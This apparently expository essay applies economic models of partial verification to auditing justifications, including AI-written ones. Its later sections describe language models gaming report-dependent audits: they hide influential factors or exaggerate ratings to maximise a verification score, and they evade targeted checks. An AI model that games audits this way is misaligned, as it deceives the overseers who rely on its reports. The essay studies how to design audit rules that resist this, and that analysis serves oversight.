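The two cases differ in how much one value reveals by itself. A monitor with an accuracy of 0.8 has an 80 percent chance of being good, whatever the writer says about it. The fair random mechanism ignores this information, because it accepts a monitor whose tested score is 0.1 as long as the writer reported 0.1. In the lawyer's case, one witness's account reveals nothing by itself, because the chance that the other witness's account differs is the same whatever the first account is. An investigation is therefore useful only for catching a lie. If the lawyer knows which witness the judge will investigate, he will lie about the other.

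Glazer and Rubinstein prove that with two facts and all combinations equally likely, the manager needs no randomness if two conditions hold. A higher score must always be better evidence, and the set of poor monitors must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two poor monitors' scores also describes a poor monitor. In their example where only the first condition holds, tossing a coin again does better than any rule without randomness.

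A third fact can also make randomness necessary, even when the problem is one of adding up, like the monitor's two scores. Suppose each of three facts is either good or bad, and the request is justified if at least two are good. The best rule asks the speaker to name two good facts and checks one of them at random. It makes an expected total of 1.5 mistakes across the eight combinations, while a predictable rule makes at least two.

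Randomness doesn't always help when one value reveals nothing. If the lawyer had to show that the witnesses agree, the judge could do no better than to reject every request, which gives I mistakes. With ten accounts, that is ten mistakes in a hundred combinations, compared with 45 for the fair random mechanism. Accepting half of the 90 unjustified combinations causes more mistakes than rejecting the ten justified ones.

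Two rules can also make the same number of mistakes but accept different combinations. In one example on a five-by-five grid, both the fair random mechanism and the rule "show me a 5" make eight mistakes. The fair random mechanism accepts 17 of the 25 combinations on average, and all its mistakes are unjustified acceptances. "Show me a 5" accepts nine, and makes four unjustified acceptances and four unjustified rejections. A manager who would lose more by buying a poor monitor than by missing a good one should prefer "show me a 5".

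### The worst case

With two facts, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time, however likely the various combinations are. Let δ be the probability that the request is justified. If the manager rejects everything, she is wrong with probability δ. Under the fair random mechanism, she accepts every justified request. A speaker whose request is unjustified must lie about at least one fact to make it seem justified, and the mechanism catches the lie at least half the time, so she is wrong with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. She can choose the better rule for her δ, so her error probability is at most the smaller of δ and (1 − δ)/2. This is largest at δ = 1/3, where both equal 1/3. The bound can't be lowered, because when a lawyer must show a judge that the witnesses agree on one of three accounts, the judge's best rule is wrong exactly a third of the time.

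With ten claims, the guarantee is much weaker. If only one claim is false, a random check misses it nine times in ten, so the second number becomes 0.9 × (1 − δ). The two rules then guarantee only that the manager is wrong at most 9/19 of the time, or about 47 percent.

### Whether the listener would follow the rule anyway

So far the manager has had to follow her rule. Glazer and Rubinstein call a rule *credible* if she would follow it even when she didn't have to, and they prove that with two facts, at least one best rule is always credible. This is surprising because she could infer the likely truth from what the speaker says and then prefer to depart from the rule. The proof uses the dual of the linear programme, a companion problem with the same optimal value. The dual's solution describes how unjustified speakers should distribute their lies so that the manager has no reason to depart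 from her rule.

For example, in the lawyer's case with three accounts, suppose lawyers whose witnesses disagree tell the truth, and those whose witnesses agree choose their lies in the proportions the dual gives. The claim that the first witness gave account 1 and the second gave account 3 is then true half the time. A quarter of the time both witnesses really gave account 1, and a quarter of the time both gave account 3.

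If the judge decides without investigating, she is wrong half the time. If she investigates the first witness and finds account 1, the claim is twice as likely to be true as false, so she releases the suspect. If she finds account 3, she knows the lawyer lied. Overall she is wrong a quarter of the time, and the same is true if she investigates the second witness. She therefore has no reason to stop using a coin flip to choose which witness to investigate.

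She has no reason to prefer the coin either. If she always investigated the first witness, lawyers would learn to lie about the second. The result also requires lawyers to choose the right mixture of lies, though they are indifferent between several. The proof shows that such a mixture exists, but nothing forces lawyers to adopt it. The proof also assumes that the one check takes no time or effort, whereas the clinic's manager gives up an afternoon. Glazer and Rubinstein do not base their argument on credibility, because a listener may keep to a rule for other reasons, such as her reputation.

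### Experiments with two cards

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested the model on 540 students at the University of Nottingham, half as senders and half as receivers, over 30 rounds with changing partners. In each round the computer dealt the sender a blue and an orange card, each worth 1 to 9. A hand was good if the cards summed to at least 11 in some sessions and at least 9 in others. The sender reported both values, truthfully or not, and the receiver accepted or rejected. Senders earned 50 pence for every acceptance, and receivers 50 pence for every correct decision. Senders paid no fine for lying, and receivers could not commit to a rule.

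In some sessions the receiver saw only the report, in others she chose one card to look at, and in others the sender chose which card to show her. The last version is based on a model that Glazer and Rubinstein published in 2006, which has no spoken report. When the hand must total at least 11, the best rule leads the receiver to accept if at least one card is 7 or higher, whether she or the sender chooses the card. This rule gives the wrong decision for 15 of the 81 possible hands, so it is right 81 percent of the time.

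| Share of correct decisions | No card seen | Receiver chooses the card | Sender chooses the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 11: observed | 52% | 78% | 77% |
| Threshold 11: best possible in equilibrium | 56% | 81% | 81% |
| Threshold 9: observed | 64% | 87% | 83% |
| Threshold 9: best possible in equilibrium | 66% | 89% | 89% |

Checking one card helped receivers considerably. When receivers chose which card to check, their results did not differ significantly from the theoretical best in equilibrium, but they fell measurably short of it when senders chose.

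The checks did little to make senders more honest. Senders reported 12 to 16 percent of bad hands truthfully without checks and 19 to 23 percent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. This fits the theory, since a sender with a bad hand had nothing to lose by lying, though it is perhaps surprising that so many told the truth.

The checks changed how senders lied. When the receiver could choose which card to check, senders with bad hands made a report that just reached the threshold 42 percent of the time, about twice as often as without checks. For example, a sender holding a 7 and a 1 might report a 7 and a 4. Most senders with a bad hand and one high card reported the high card truthfully and inflated the low one.

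Receivers behaved rather like random auditors. With the threshold at 11, they checked the higher of the two reported values 65 percent of the time, and no receiver checked it every time. About 30 percent of their checks on hands reported as good exposed a lie. Receivers rejected 95 percent of those hands, which was the right choice because only about a tenth of them were good. When the checked card matched the report, receivers usually accepted, even if the card was low.

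Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), an earlier version of the same paper, calculates the payoffs various rules would have produced against the lies these senders told. The table below shows the results for a threshold of 11, plus one rule from the 2023 version.

| Rule for the receiver | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Reject every hand | 56.2% |
| Check the lower report, accept if it is true | 75.3% |
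| What receivers achieved | 78.2% |
| Check at random, accept if the report is true | 79.2% |
| The same, but require a reported sum of at least 12 | 82.0% |
| Check the higher report, accept if it is true | 83.1% |
| Check the higher report, accept if it is true and at least 7 | 84.8% |
| Best response to each report | 85.3% |

Each of these rules, except the one that rejects every hand, also requires the sender to claim a good hand. The rule that scored 84.8 percent is one of Glazer and Rubinstein's optimal rules. It came within half a percentage point of the best response, so a receiver who knew all the senders' habits would have gained almost nothing by departing from it. This is better evidence for credibility than the proof alone provides, because the equilibrium requires senders to spread their lies over many reports, and these senders concentrated theirs on sums of exactly 11.

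Receivers could have learned more from the reports. Only 27 percent of hands were good when the reported sum was 11, compared with 65 percent when it was higher. Yet receivers who chose the card themselves were no more suspicious of an 11. Requiring a 12 would have improved random checking by almost three percentage points, although senders could easily have learned to report 12 instead.

The remaining honesty also helped random checking more than it helped the optimal rule. If every sender with a bad hand had lied as well as possible, random checking would have been right about 73 percent of the time instead of 79, while the optimal rule would have dropped only from about 85 to 81. An AI system that training has made good at winning acceptance may behave more like such a sender than like these students, in which case the lower figures are safer to plan with.

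In the first version of the paper, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2018) expected receivers to do better when the sender chose the card, because showing one's best card is a more obvious strategy than always checking the higher report. Senders showed the higher card 96 percent of the time, but receivers did no better overall. With the threshold at 11, receivers accepted 68 percent of the bad hands that contained a high card when the sender chose, compared with 44 percent when they chose the card themselves. They were better at rejecting bad hands without a high card when the sender chose, which roughly offset the difference.

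In this game, the receiver can let the sender choose which claim to check without doing worse, because the best rule needs no randomness. In the lawyer example, giving up that choice would hurt the judge. A lawyer whose witnesses agree would describe one truthfully, lie about the other, and invite the judge to investigate the first. The judge would then make at least I − 1 mistakes, whereas choosing the witness by a coin toss would limit her to I/2.

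## Checking one claim when the evaluator gives a graded score

When the manager can only accept or reject, a writer with a poor monitor has nothing to lose by lying. Many evaluators give graded responses instead. A grading program may award points for each supported claim, and a clinic may order two monitors or twenty depending on how strong the case is. A writer with a modest but honest case then risks losing what that case would have earned by lying, so a single check can be much more effective.

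Carroll and Egorov's *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (2019) studies a sender who knows several facts about himself and wants to make the best possible impression on a receiver, who can verify one of them. The receiver wants only to learn the facts. She commits in advance to how likely she is to check each fact, given his message. She can't control what he gains from the impression he makes, just as an interviewer can't if she must report truthfully to her supervisor. Glazer and Rubinstein's accept-or-reject model corresponds to the case where the sender's payoff can take only two values.

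### One test for two skills

In Carroll and Egorov's opening example, a firm hiring a programmer cares about the sum of his maths skill x and coding skill y. Each skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The candidate knows both, and the firm can test one. If the firm always tests maths, it learns x and nothing about y. If it lets him pick the test, he picks his better subject, so from a maths result of x the firm also learns that y is at most x, and its best estimate of the total is 1.5x.

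The firm can learn both skills exactly if it instead lets him choose the odds of each test. It asks him to report p = x/(x + y), the share of his total skill that is maths. It then tests maths with probability p and coding with probability 1 − p. It finds his total skill by dividing a maths result by p or a coding result by 1 − p.

Suppose x is 0.3 and y is 0.6, so the true share is 1/3.

| Share he reports | Total inferred after a maths test | Total inferred after a coding test | Average impression |
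|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (true) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1/2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1/4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

If he reports 1/2, a coding test makes him look better than he is, but he is now less likely to get one. The two effects cancel for any p strictly between 0 and 1, since p × (x/p) + (1 − p) × (y/(1 − p)) = x + y.

The candidate earns the same on average whether he misreports or tells the truth. Honesty becomes strictly better if his payoff rises more and more slowly as the evaluator's impression of him improves. For example, if his salary is the square root of the total the evaluator infers, he earns 0.949 by telling the truth and 0.935 on average by reporting 1/2. Carroll and Egorov prove that a rule that reveals everything still does so after any such concave change to the payoff.

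The rule can fail when the payoff curves the other way. Suppose the firm hires anyone whose inferred total is at least 1, which turns the graded score back into an accept-or-reject decision. This candidate then never gets the job by telling the truth, but gets it half the time by reporting 1/2.

### A score made of separate points

The same idea works for a list of claims. Suppose the clinic's manager gives up to 100 points, and the claim about the failure rate is worth 20. She picks one claim to check, with probability proportional to its points, and gives the whole justification zero if that claim is false. If the writer invents the failure rate and the other nine claims are true, she catches the false claim 20 percent of the time. The expected score is 80, which is what the nine true claims would have earned without it. However many claims the writer invents, the expected score equals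 the total points for the true claims.

This is the deterrence condition with a penalty of zero. For the invented failure rate, H is 80 and g is 20, so the detection probability must be at least 20/100, and it is exactly 20/100. For a writer with no true claims, H is 0, so detection must be certain, and it is, because every claim the evaluator could draw is false. She must check a claim in every justification, however. If she skipped one justification in ten, a writer that invented everything would average 10 points.

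Carroll and Egorov prove that when points add up, no other odds let the receiver learn everything. If the manager were equally likely to check each of the ten claims, a writer that invented the failure rate would average 90 points instead of 80. To deter this while keeping equal odds, she would have to add a penalty of at least 100 points.

To set the odds of checking each claim, the evaluator needs to know how many points the claim is worth to the writer, but not how common good monitors are. The odds depend on what the writer says, so the audit is not report-independent. That does no harm here because the odds exactly track the points at stake, but other ways of basing the odds on the report can backfire.

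### Claims that overlap and claims that need each other

The number of points a claim adds can depend on which other claims are true. For example, two studies of the same monitor's accuracy overlap, so the second adds less once the first is established. Economists call a payoff *submodular* if each claim adds the same or less when more of the other claims are true, and *supermodular* if each claim adds the same or more. If each claim always adds the same amount, the payoff is both. In the table below, a justification with two true claims, A and B, always earns 6 points, and the rows differ in how much one true claim earns by itself.

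| How the claims combine | Neither true | Only A true | Only B true | Both true | Lowest chance of checking A | Lowest chance of checking B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| They overlap (submodular) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| They add up | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| They reinforce each other (supermodular) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

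The last two columns are calculated for the writer most tempted to lie. If only B is true and the writer invents A, it earns 6 unless the manager checks A. For lying to earn no more on average than telling the truth, she must check A with probability at least 1 − (payoff for B alone)/6. She makes only one check, so her probabilities of checking A and B sum to 1. That is enough for the first three rows but not for the last two, where the probabilities would have to sum to 4/3 and 2.

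Carroll and Egorov's exact condition covers any number of claims. Let V(a) be the payoff when the receiver believes all the claims in a, and let V(a|S) be the payoff when she believes only those in the set S and considers the rest worthless. Give every possible set S a weight λ_S of zero or more, such that for each claim the weights of the sets containing it sum to 1. A rule with one check can reveal everything if and only if, for every a and every such choice of weights,

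V(a) ≤ Σ λ_S V(a|S).

With two claims, this reduces to the requirement that both together earn no more than the sum of what each earns alone.

The proof uses the condition to set the probability of checking each claim. The manager divides V(a) into shares, one per claim, so that the shares of any set S add up to no more than V(a|S). She then checks each claim with a probability equal to its share divided by V(a). If only the claims in S are true, a writer that asserts every claim earns, on average, the sum of the shares of S, which is no more than it would earn by telling the truth. Such a division exists exactly when the inequality holds for all permitted weights.

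For submodular payoffs, she can put the claims in any order and set each claim's share to the payoff it adds to the claims before it. In the overlapping row, this means checking A with probability 4/6 and B with probability 2/6.

When there are three or more claims, comparing the whole with single claims is not enough. Suppose any one of three claims earns 3 points, any two also earn 3, and all three earn 6. These scores pass the single-claim comparison, because the single claims sum to 9, more than 6. But each claim belongs to two of the three pairs, so each pair can have a weight of 1/2, and the weighted sum on the right-hand side is then only 4.5. To stop a writer with two true claims from inventing the third, the manager would have to check each claim at least half the time, and with one check she cannot check all three that often.

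If all claims count equally, the condition is that the score per true claim never rises as the number of true claims grows. For example, if ten true claims earn 100 points, nine must earn at least 90 and five at least 50.

An argument that is worthless unless every step holds fails this test. A writer with nine sound steps out of ten earns nothing by admitting that the tenth is unsound, so the manager would have to check that step with certainty. Any step could be the unsound one, so she would have to check all ten. The L-principle describes the same obstacle for acceptance and rejection, and a finer scale of scores does not remove it if the writer's payoff still requires every step to hold. However, Carroll and Egorov show only that the receiver cannot learn everything in such cases, and they leave open how much she can learn from one check.

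### What the evaluator believes about a liar

In the rule for lists of claims, the writer loses its whole score for one false claim. Carroll and Egorov model this with *punishment beliefs*: when a check contradicts the message, the receiver concludes that the sender is the worst possible type, with nothing to offer on any dimension. This can be strange when the check finds some skill. If a candidate claims a maths skill of 0.8 and the test shows 0.5, the firm concludes that he has no maths skill.

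Carroll and Egorov suggest several explanations for this. The firm might slightly doubt its test, or it might have a policy of refusing anyone it catches lying. The test might also reveal only whether the stated value is right, without giving the true value.

Carroll and Egorov then examine *trusted verification*, where the receiver must believe whatever the check shows but can still think the worst of everything she did not check. As before, she can learn everything whenever the payoff is submodular, and she cannot when it is strictly supermodular, meaning that claims always reinforce each other. But the simple formula for the odds of checking each claim can fail. Suppose the payoff is the higher of two skills, and a sender with skills of 1 and 1 reports 1 and 2. Under the formula, the receiver tests each skill half the time. The sender earns 2 when she tests the first skill and at least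 1 when she tests the second and exposes the lie, so he averages at least 1.5, more than the 1 he would earn by being honest. In this example, she can prevent the lie from paying off by always testing the higher reported skill. For submodular payoffs in general, Carroll and Egorov prove that suitable odds exist but know of no simple formula for them.

Trusted verification can also make full learning impossible where punishment beliefs would allow it. Suppose each of two claims can be strong, weak or worthless. Two strong claims earn 6 points, one strong claim earns 3 with or without a weak one, two weak claims earn 2, and one weak claim earns 1. A writer with one strong and one weak claim may present the weak one as strong. Under punishment beliefs, the writer gets zero if caught, and the manager can deter the lie by checking each claim half the time. Under trusted verification, the writer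 still gets the one point the weak claim deserves, so the manager would have to check each claim at least three-fifths of the time. She can't do that because she can check only one claim.

The two assumptions lead to the same result when a claim is either true or worthless. If the manager checks a claim and finds that the writer invented it, she can score it zero without contradicting what she found. The assumptions lead to different results when the writer exaggerates, for example by reporting a small user survey as a large clinical trial.

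The firm doesn't need to punish the programmer in his test. He reports only a ratio, so almost any test result is consistent with some honest candidate, and the firm never catches him in a lie. If he does lie, the firm draws the wrong conclusion about him, which on average doesn't help him. Carroll and Egorov extend this method to submodular payoffs that change smoothly. The method also tolerates small mistakes better than rules that ask for exact values. Under those rules, a candidate who slightly misjudges his maths skill could lose everything after a test, whereas a slightly wrong ratio makes the firm's estimate only slightly wrong. They also report that when the test is a little noisy, rules that ask for exact values fail, while in one worked case a ratio-type rule still reveals the skills almost perfectly.

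Having the sender report only the ratio also gives the receiver a reason to check a claim. When points add up, it does not matter to her which claim she checks, so she has no reason to depart from the odds. But if the sender has already told her all the values and she expects him to be honest, even an easy check seems pointless. If he has told her only the ratio, she still needs the check to learn the total.

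All of these rules assume that the sender knows his own type. Carroll and Egorov imagine a professor who asks students to report their relative strengths and then asks one random question. She might do better with several questions, because students may not know their strengths and one answer is a noisy measure. An AI system that can't tell which of its claims lack support has the same problem as the students. No audit rule can make it report what it doesn't know, but a rule might give it a reason to find out.

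### When the evaluator sets the payments

In Carroll and Egorov's model, the sender's payoff from each impression is fixed. In *Computational principal-agent problems* (Azar and Micali, 2018), the principal designs the payments herself. She wants to know the value of a function of many inputs, such as a total over a hundred experiments. An agent can learn the inputs more cheaply than she can. He reports only the result, and she may check inputs before paying him.

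If the function is a sum, one random check is enough. In a simplified version for true-or-false claims, the agent reports the share r of claims that are true. The principal checks one claim at random and pays 2 − 2(r − t)², where t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. This is a form of the Brier score, a standard way to reward accurate probability forecasts. If eight of ten claims are true, the agent earns an average of 1.68 by reporting 0.8 and 1.60 by reporting 1.

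An agent that exaggerates loses twice the square of the exaggeration, so small exaggerations reduce its payment very little. Overstating the share by one claim in ten lowers the payment by only 0.02. If the agent also gained 0.4 from looking better, the principal would have to multiply the payments by at least 20 to offset that gain. Azar and Micali also scale up the payments, but they do so to give the agent a reason to do the work of learning the inputs.

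The scheme also rewards an accurate report rather than true claims. This does no harm in Azar and Micali's model, where the agent cannot change the inputs, but an AI system that writes its own claims can change them. It would earn the maximum of 2 by inventing all ten claims and admitting it, so an evaluator would have to reward true claims separately.

If the evaluator can set the payments freely, she can get an honest report on an argument that needs every step. Suppose she asks the writer whether all ten steps hold. If the writer says yes, she checks one at random and pays 1 if it holds and nothing otherwise. If the writer says no, she pays 0.95. When all ten hold, "yes" earns 1. When one is false, "yes" earns only 0.9 on average, so "no" earns more. The writer does best by being honest in both cases, but only because the evaluator pays almost as much for admitting a failure as for a sound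 argument, which leaves the writer little reason to repair the faulty step.

Azar and Micali show that, for some functions, no payment scheme works if the agent makes only one report. Their example is the product of inputs between −1 and 1. If every input is either 1 or −1, changing one of them changes the product's sign, so the principal learns nothing about the product until she has checked every input. This argument does not apply to whether all ten steps hold, because the answer is no whether one step is false or all ten are.

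They get round this difficulty by letting the agent report twice. A theorem of Kolmogorov's lets them write any continuous function of n inputs as a sum of 2n + 1 terms, each depending on its own weighted total of the inputs. The agent first reports the final answer. The principal then picks one of the totals at random, asks for its value, and checks one input. This single check is enough to get an answer as close to the truth as she likes, but the payment for the intermediate total has to outweigh anything the agent could gain by distorting the final answer. With ten inputs, contributions to each total between −1 and 1, and a permitted squared error of 0.01 across the totals, their formula weights the second payment more than 1.26 million times as heavily as the first. The result proves that such a scheme exists, but the scheme is hardly practical in this form.

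### Ways of scoring AI justifications

Neither Carroll and Egorov nor Azar and Micali discuss AI systems, so matching their cases to ways of scoring justifications requires interpretation. A grader that adds up points for supported claims resembles the additive case, provided that one claim found false forfeits the whole score. If the grader deducted only that claim's points, a writer that invented the failure rate, which is worth 20 points, would average 96 points, compared with 80 for leaving it out. A grader that gives less credit for each further source on the same point resembles the submodular case. The clearest case of complements is a mathematical proof graded as correct only if every step is valid, and checking one random step is a poor basis for that grade.

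An all-or-nothing score does not always make claims complements. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a training method that gives a language model's answer a reward of 1 if a comparison with retrieved documents finds no contradiction, and 0 otherwise. One contradicted claim loses the whole reward, much as it does under punishment beliefs. But a model that leaves out a doubtful claim, or says it does not know, can still get 1, so under this reward alone it gains nothing by inventing the claim. The claims would be complements if the grader also required the answer to contain all ten.

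Who controls the payoff also matters. A developer who trains a model can choose its rewards, as Azar and Micali's principal does, and could reward it for admitting that a step is missing. The clinic's manager usually can't change the writer's incentives. If training rewarded only the highest-scoring of several answers, the writer would have a reason to gamble on a check that happens to favor its answer, even if the points for each claim added up perfectly.

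## Choosing which claim to check

Carroll and Egorov's evaluator bases the odds of checking each claim on the points that claim earns. A manager with time for one check might instead choose the claim that the writer calls most important, because an error there would do the most harm, or the claim that looks most doubtful, because it is the most likely to be false. Both rules make the audit *report-dependent*, meaning that what the writer says changes the odds of a check. Economists have good reasons for letting audits depend on reports, but a recent study of language models shows that this can go badly wrong.

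### How a writer can avoid each kind of check

Under a uniform draw, the writer can lower a claim's odds of a check only by adding more claims.

If the manager draws claims with probability proportional to the importance the writer gives them, the writer can make its invented claims less likely to be checked by giving them low ratings. Suppose it rates nine true claims 5 out of 5 and the invented failure rate 1. The manager then draws the invented claim with probability 1/46, or never if the writer can rate it 0.

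If she always checks the most doubtful claim, a writer that can predict her suspicions can give the invented failure rate an unremarkable value and include a true but startling claim for her to trace. She can act on her suspicions more safely if they come from something the writer can't see or influence, such as the clinic's own repair records. Checking the most doubtful claim also works better against honest mistakes, because a writer that doesn't know about an error has no reason to disguise it.

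Under a mixture, the manager sometimes picks the claim to check uniformly at random and otherwise uses her judgment. However well the writer hides a fabrication from her judgment, the random picks guarantee it a minimum chance of being checked, called the *floor*. The table applies the deterrence condition to the decent monitor, assuming one check per justification and one fabrication, hidden as well as the rule allows.

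| How the manager picks the claim | Chance that she checks the fabrication | Smallest penalty that deters it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 10% | 3 |
| By stated importance (1 against nine 5s) | 2.2% | about 17 |
| The most doubtful claim | 0 | none suffices |
| Half uniformly, half the most doubtful | 5% | 7 |
| One-tenth uniformly, otherwise the most doubtful | 1% | 39 |

A small floor therefore requires a large penalty if the writer can evade the targeted checks completely. The manager avoids this trade-off if she adds targeted checks to the uniform ones instead of replacing them. *Mechanical TA 2* (2021) describes peer-grading software that permits this arrangement. By default, the software gives teaching assistants a random set of assignments to regrade. Instructors can change the rule to target high grades, and assistants can add checks, for example where the student graders disagreed.

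### Asking a model what influenced its answer

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied the weighted draw in detail. The justifications they studied are unusual because the claims are about the model's own behaviour. A model answers a question whose input has several separable parts, or *factors*, and then rates from 0 to 1 how much each factor influenced the answer. A verifier checks a rating by replacing the factor, asking the question again and seeing whether the answer changes. The factor's true influence, Δ, is the probability that replacing it changes the answer.

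In one example, a manager must choose between two job candidates. The factors are the candidates' identity, their behaviour, their qualifications, the job's requirements and the wording of the question. If swapping "White man" for "Asian woman" leaves the answer unchanged, identity has an influence of 0. If removing the requirement for punctuality changes the answer, the job's requirements have an influence of 1.

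This measures how sensitive the answer is to a particular set of replacements, but does not reveal the model's internal reasoning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that replacing one factor at a time also misses cases where two factors matter only in combination.

The exchange between the verifier and the model is treated as a *verification game*. The verifier first commits to a scoring rule and an audit rule. Given both rules, the model chooses its ratings to maximise its expected score. Each check requires several new queries to the model, so the verifier can check only some of the factors.

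The score is the *Counterfactual Brier Score*. For each checked factor, the model loses the squared difference between its rating p and the share of replacements that changed the answer. With r replacements, the expected loss from one check is

(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/r.

The first term is the model's own error. The second is noise from the small number of replacements. For example, if a factor changes the answer half the time and the verifier tries three replacements, the measured share is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so even a correct rating of 0.5 never matches it and has an average loss of 1/12. The noise doesn't depend on p, so if the chance of a check is fixed, the model does best by reporting p = Δ. A score with this property is called *proper*.

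### Why a proper score can still reward silence

Now suppose the verifier checks factors in proportion to their ratings. With k checks, she checks factor j with probability k × p_j/(sum of all ratings), and if every rating is zero she checks nothing. The model's expected score is minus the sum, over all factors, of this probability times the expected loss from a check. The score can never be positive, so a model that rates every factor zero gets the highest possible score, zero. An honest model loses a little every time the verifier checks a factor with an influence strictly between 0 and 1. The score is still proper for any factor the verifier has decided to check, but the model's ratings now affect which factors she checks.

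This argument depends on the noise. In the hiring example, every influence is 0 or 1, so the noise vanishes and an honest report also scores zero. Zhang and colleagues say that a rational model would rate everything zero in this example, but under their formula it would score the same by telling the truth.

Proportional auditing can miss factors that affected the answer, as one of their cases shows. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was told that Helen had failed the maths questions in an engineering interview while John had done very well, and it answered that John was good at maths. Replacing the factors showed that the answer depended on identity, qualifications and the wording of the question. The model had rated identity and qualifications 0, behaviour 1, context 0.7 and wording 0.1. A single proportional check would therefore fall on behaviour or context 94 percent of the time and never on identity or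 qualifications.

Giving the model a bonus B for every factor that it rates above zero and the verifier checks would stop silence from earning anything, but it would reward exaggeration. If the model gives a factor with no influence a rating of p, a check on that factor is now worth B − p² to the model, which is positive for any rating between 0 and the square root of B. The model does best with a rating high enough to attract checks but low enough to keep the error small, which was about 0.39 with the bonus Zhang and colleagues chose.

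A simulation tested how these incentives affect an agent that maximises its expected score exactly. It used influences measured in 4,000 answers from five language models.

| Audit rule | Factors hidden | Factors exaggerated | Factors rated truthfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the ratings | 36.9% | 0% | 63.1% |
| Proportional, with a bonus | 0.4% | 63.1% | 36.5% |
| Independent of the ratings | 0% | 0% | 100% |

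The 36.9 percent probably understates the problem, because an agent that rates every factor zero is automatically truthful about factors with no influence. The bonus led the agent to exaggerate exactly 63.1 percent of factors. This suggests that those factors had no measured influence, and that without the bonus the agent hid every factor that mattered. The effect of merging factors into broader groups is consistent with this. On the social-bias questions, hiding rose from 43 percent with five factors to 80 percent with two, as expected if more of the merged factors had some influence.

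Changing the score did not stop the agent from hiding factors. On a sample of 600 answers, it hid 39.7 percent of factors under both the Brier score and a logarithmic score, and 26.1 percent under a third proper score.

### How large a floor has to be

If the odds of checking each factor are fixed and above zero, hiding a factor no longer protects it, and the honest report is the unique best one. The noise remains, but the model can't avoid it. The verifier doesn't have to give up targeting entirely, however. Zhang and colleagues propose spending a share α of the checks uniformly and the rest in proportion to the ratings. With n factors, the chance of checking factor j becomes

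α × k/n + (1 − α) × k × p_j/(sum of all ratings).

With α at 10 percent, the simulated agent was truthful about 98 percent of factors. The floor does not change the total number of checks.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that honesty beats rating everything zero whenever α exceeds a threshold, 1/(1 + b), where

b = (sum of Δ) × (sum of Δ²) / (n × sum of Δ²(1 − Δ)/r).

The threshold depends heavily on how often each factor changes the answer. With three replacements per check, it is 25 percent if every factor changes the answer half the time, and under 4 percent if every factor does so nine times in ten. A 10 percent floor is therefore not a safe default for every task.

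Zhang and colleagues point out that the theorem compares honesty only with hiding everything. In their simulations, honesty beat every partial distortion they tested once the floor reached 10 percent. But a small example shows that this does not hold in general. Suppose factor A always changes the answer and factor B changes it half the time, and the verifier makes one check with three replacements. The table shows the model's expected loss.

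| Audit rule | Honest (A = 1, B = 0.5) | Hide B only | Hide both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.028 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% floor | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| 20% floor | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.133 |
| Uniform | 0.042 | 0.167 | 0.667 |

With a 10 percent floor, the model loses more by hiding both factors than by being honest, as the theorem says, but it loses less by hiding B alone. Honesty beats hiding B only if the floor exceeds about 18 percent. Even at 20 percent, the model does slightly better by rating B about 0.45 instead of 0.5, because this moves some checks to A, where an honest rating loses nothing. The uniform rule removes even this incentive. The 10 percent floor probably did well in the simulations because most measured influences were close to 0 or 1, where there is little noise.

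### What real models did

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether five commercial models, three from the Qwen family and two from DeepSeek, would follow these incentives. The questions came from four standard sets covering social bias, arithmetic, reading comprehension and yes-or-no reasoning. Each model saw a description of the audit rule and a menu of possible reports, including the honest one, one that hid everything and one that exaggerated everything.

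When the menu listed the expected reward of each report, the models overwhelmingly chose to hide everything under proportional auditing and to be honest under report-independent auditing. When they saw only a description of the rule, they chose the honest report much less often, and the rule affected their choices far less.

In the version with rewards, the models were told to pick the option with the highest number shown. This easy test shows only that they will act on an incentive once somebody has calculated it for them. The other version is closer to the clinic's case, where the manager announces a rule and leaves the writer to work out the consequences.

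A further experiment gave the models feedback over repeated rounds. Proportional auditing led to more hiding and less accurate ratings, and the effect was clearer when the two strongest models played 20 rounds. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence about the direction of the effect and do not claim that the models had settled on their best strategy. They used models only through commercial interfaces, with random variation in the output switched off, so they note that other models or settings might behave differently.

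Writers in the clinic have a somewhat different reason for hiding things. If tracing a claim never gives a wrong result, an honest writer loses nothing when the manager checks a true claim, so only a writer with something to hide gains from calling a claim unimportant. But if the manager sometimes misreads a source and rejects a true claim, honest writers will also want to avoid checks, and the problem Zhang and colleagues describe returns.

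### Why economists let audits depend on the report

In Robert Townsend's 1979 model of *costly state verification*, two people sign a contract about an outcome that only one of them can observe for free. The other can verify it at a cost. The contract specifies in advance which reports will lead to verification, and it can leave some unchecked. An insurer, for example, doesn't need to investigate a customer who files no claim, because nobody gains by falsely reporting that nothing happened.

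Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, work out what this implies for collecting money from someone whose wealth is unknown. Their examples include a tax authority and a band of brigands demanding tribute from a village. The principal sets a payment for each level of reported wealth, a probability of auditing that report, and a different payment that replaces the first after an audit. Audits reveal wealth without error. The principal can never take more than the agent has, which rules out Becker's rare and enormous fines.

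In an efficient scheme, the principal audits a report only if someone richer would be tempted to make it. The probability of an audit falls as reported wealth rises, and she never audits the highest report. An example from the paper has three levels of wealth and audits that cost 1 each. The following scheme raises the most money after audit costs.

| Wealth reported | Share of agents | Payment without an audit | Chance of an audit | Payment after an audit confirms the report |
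|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2.2 | 0 | no audit |

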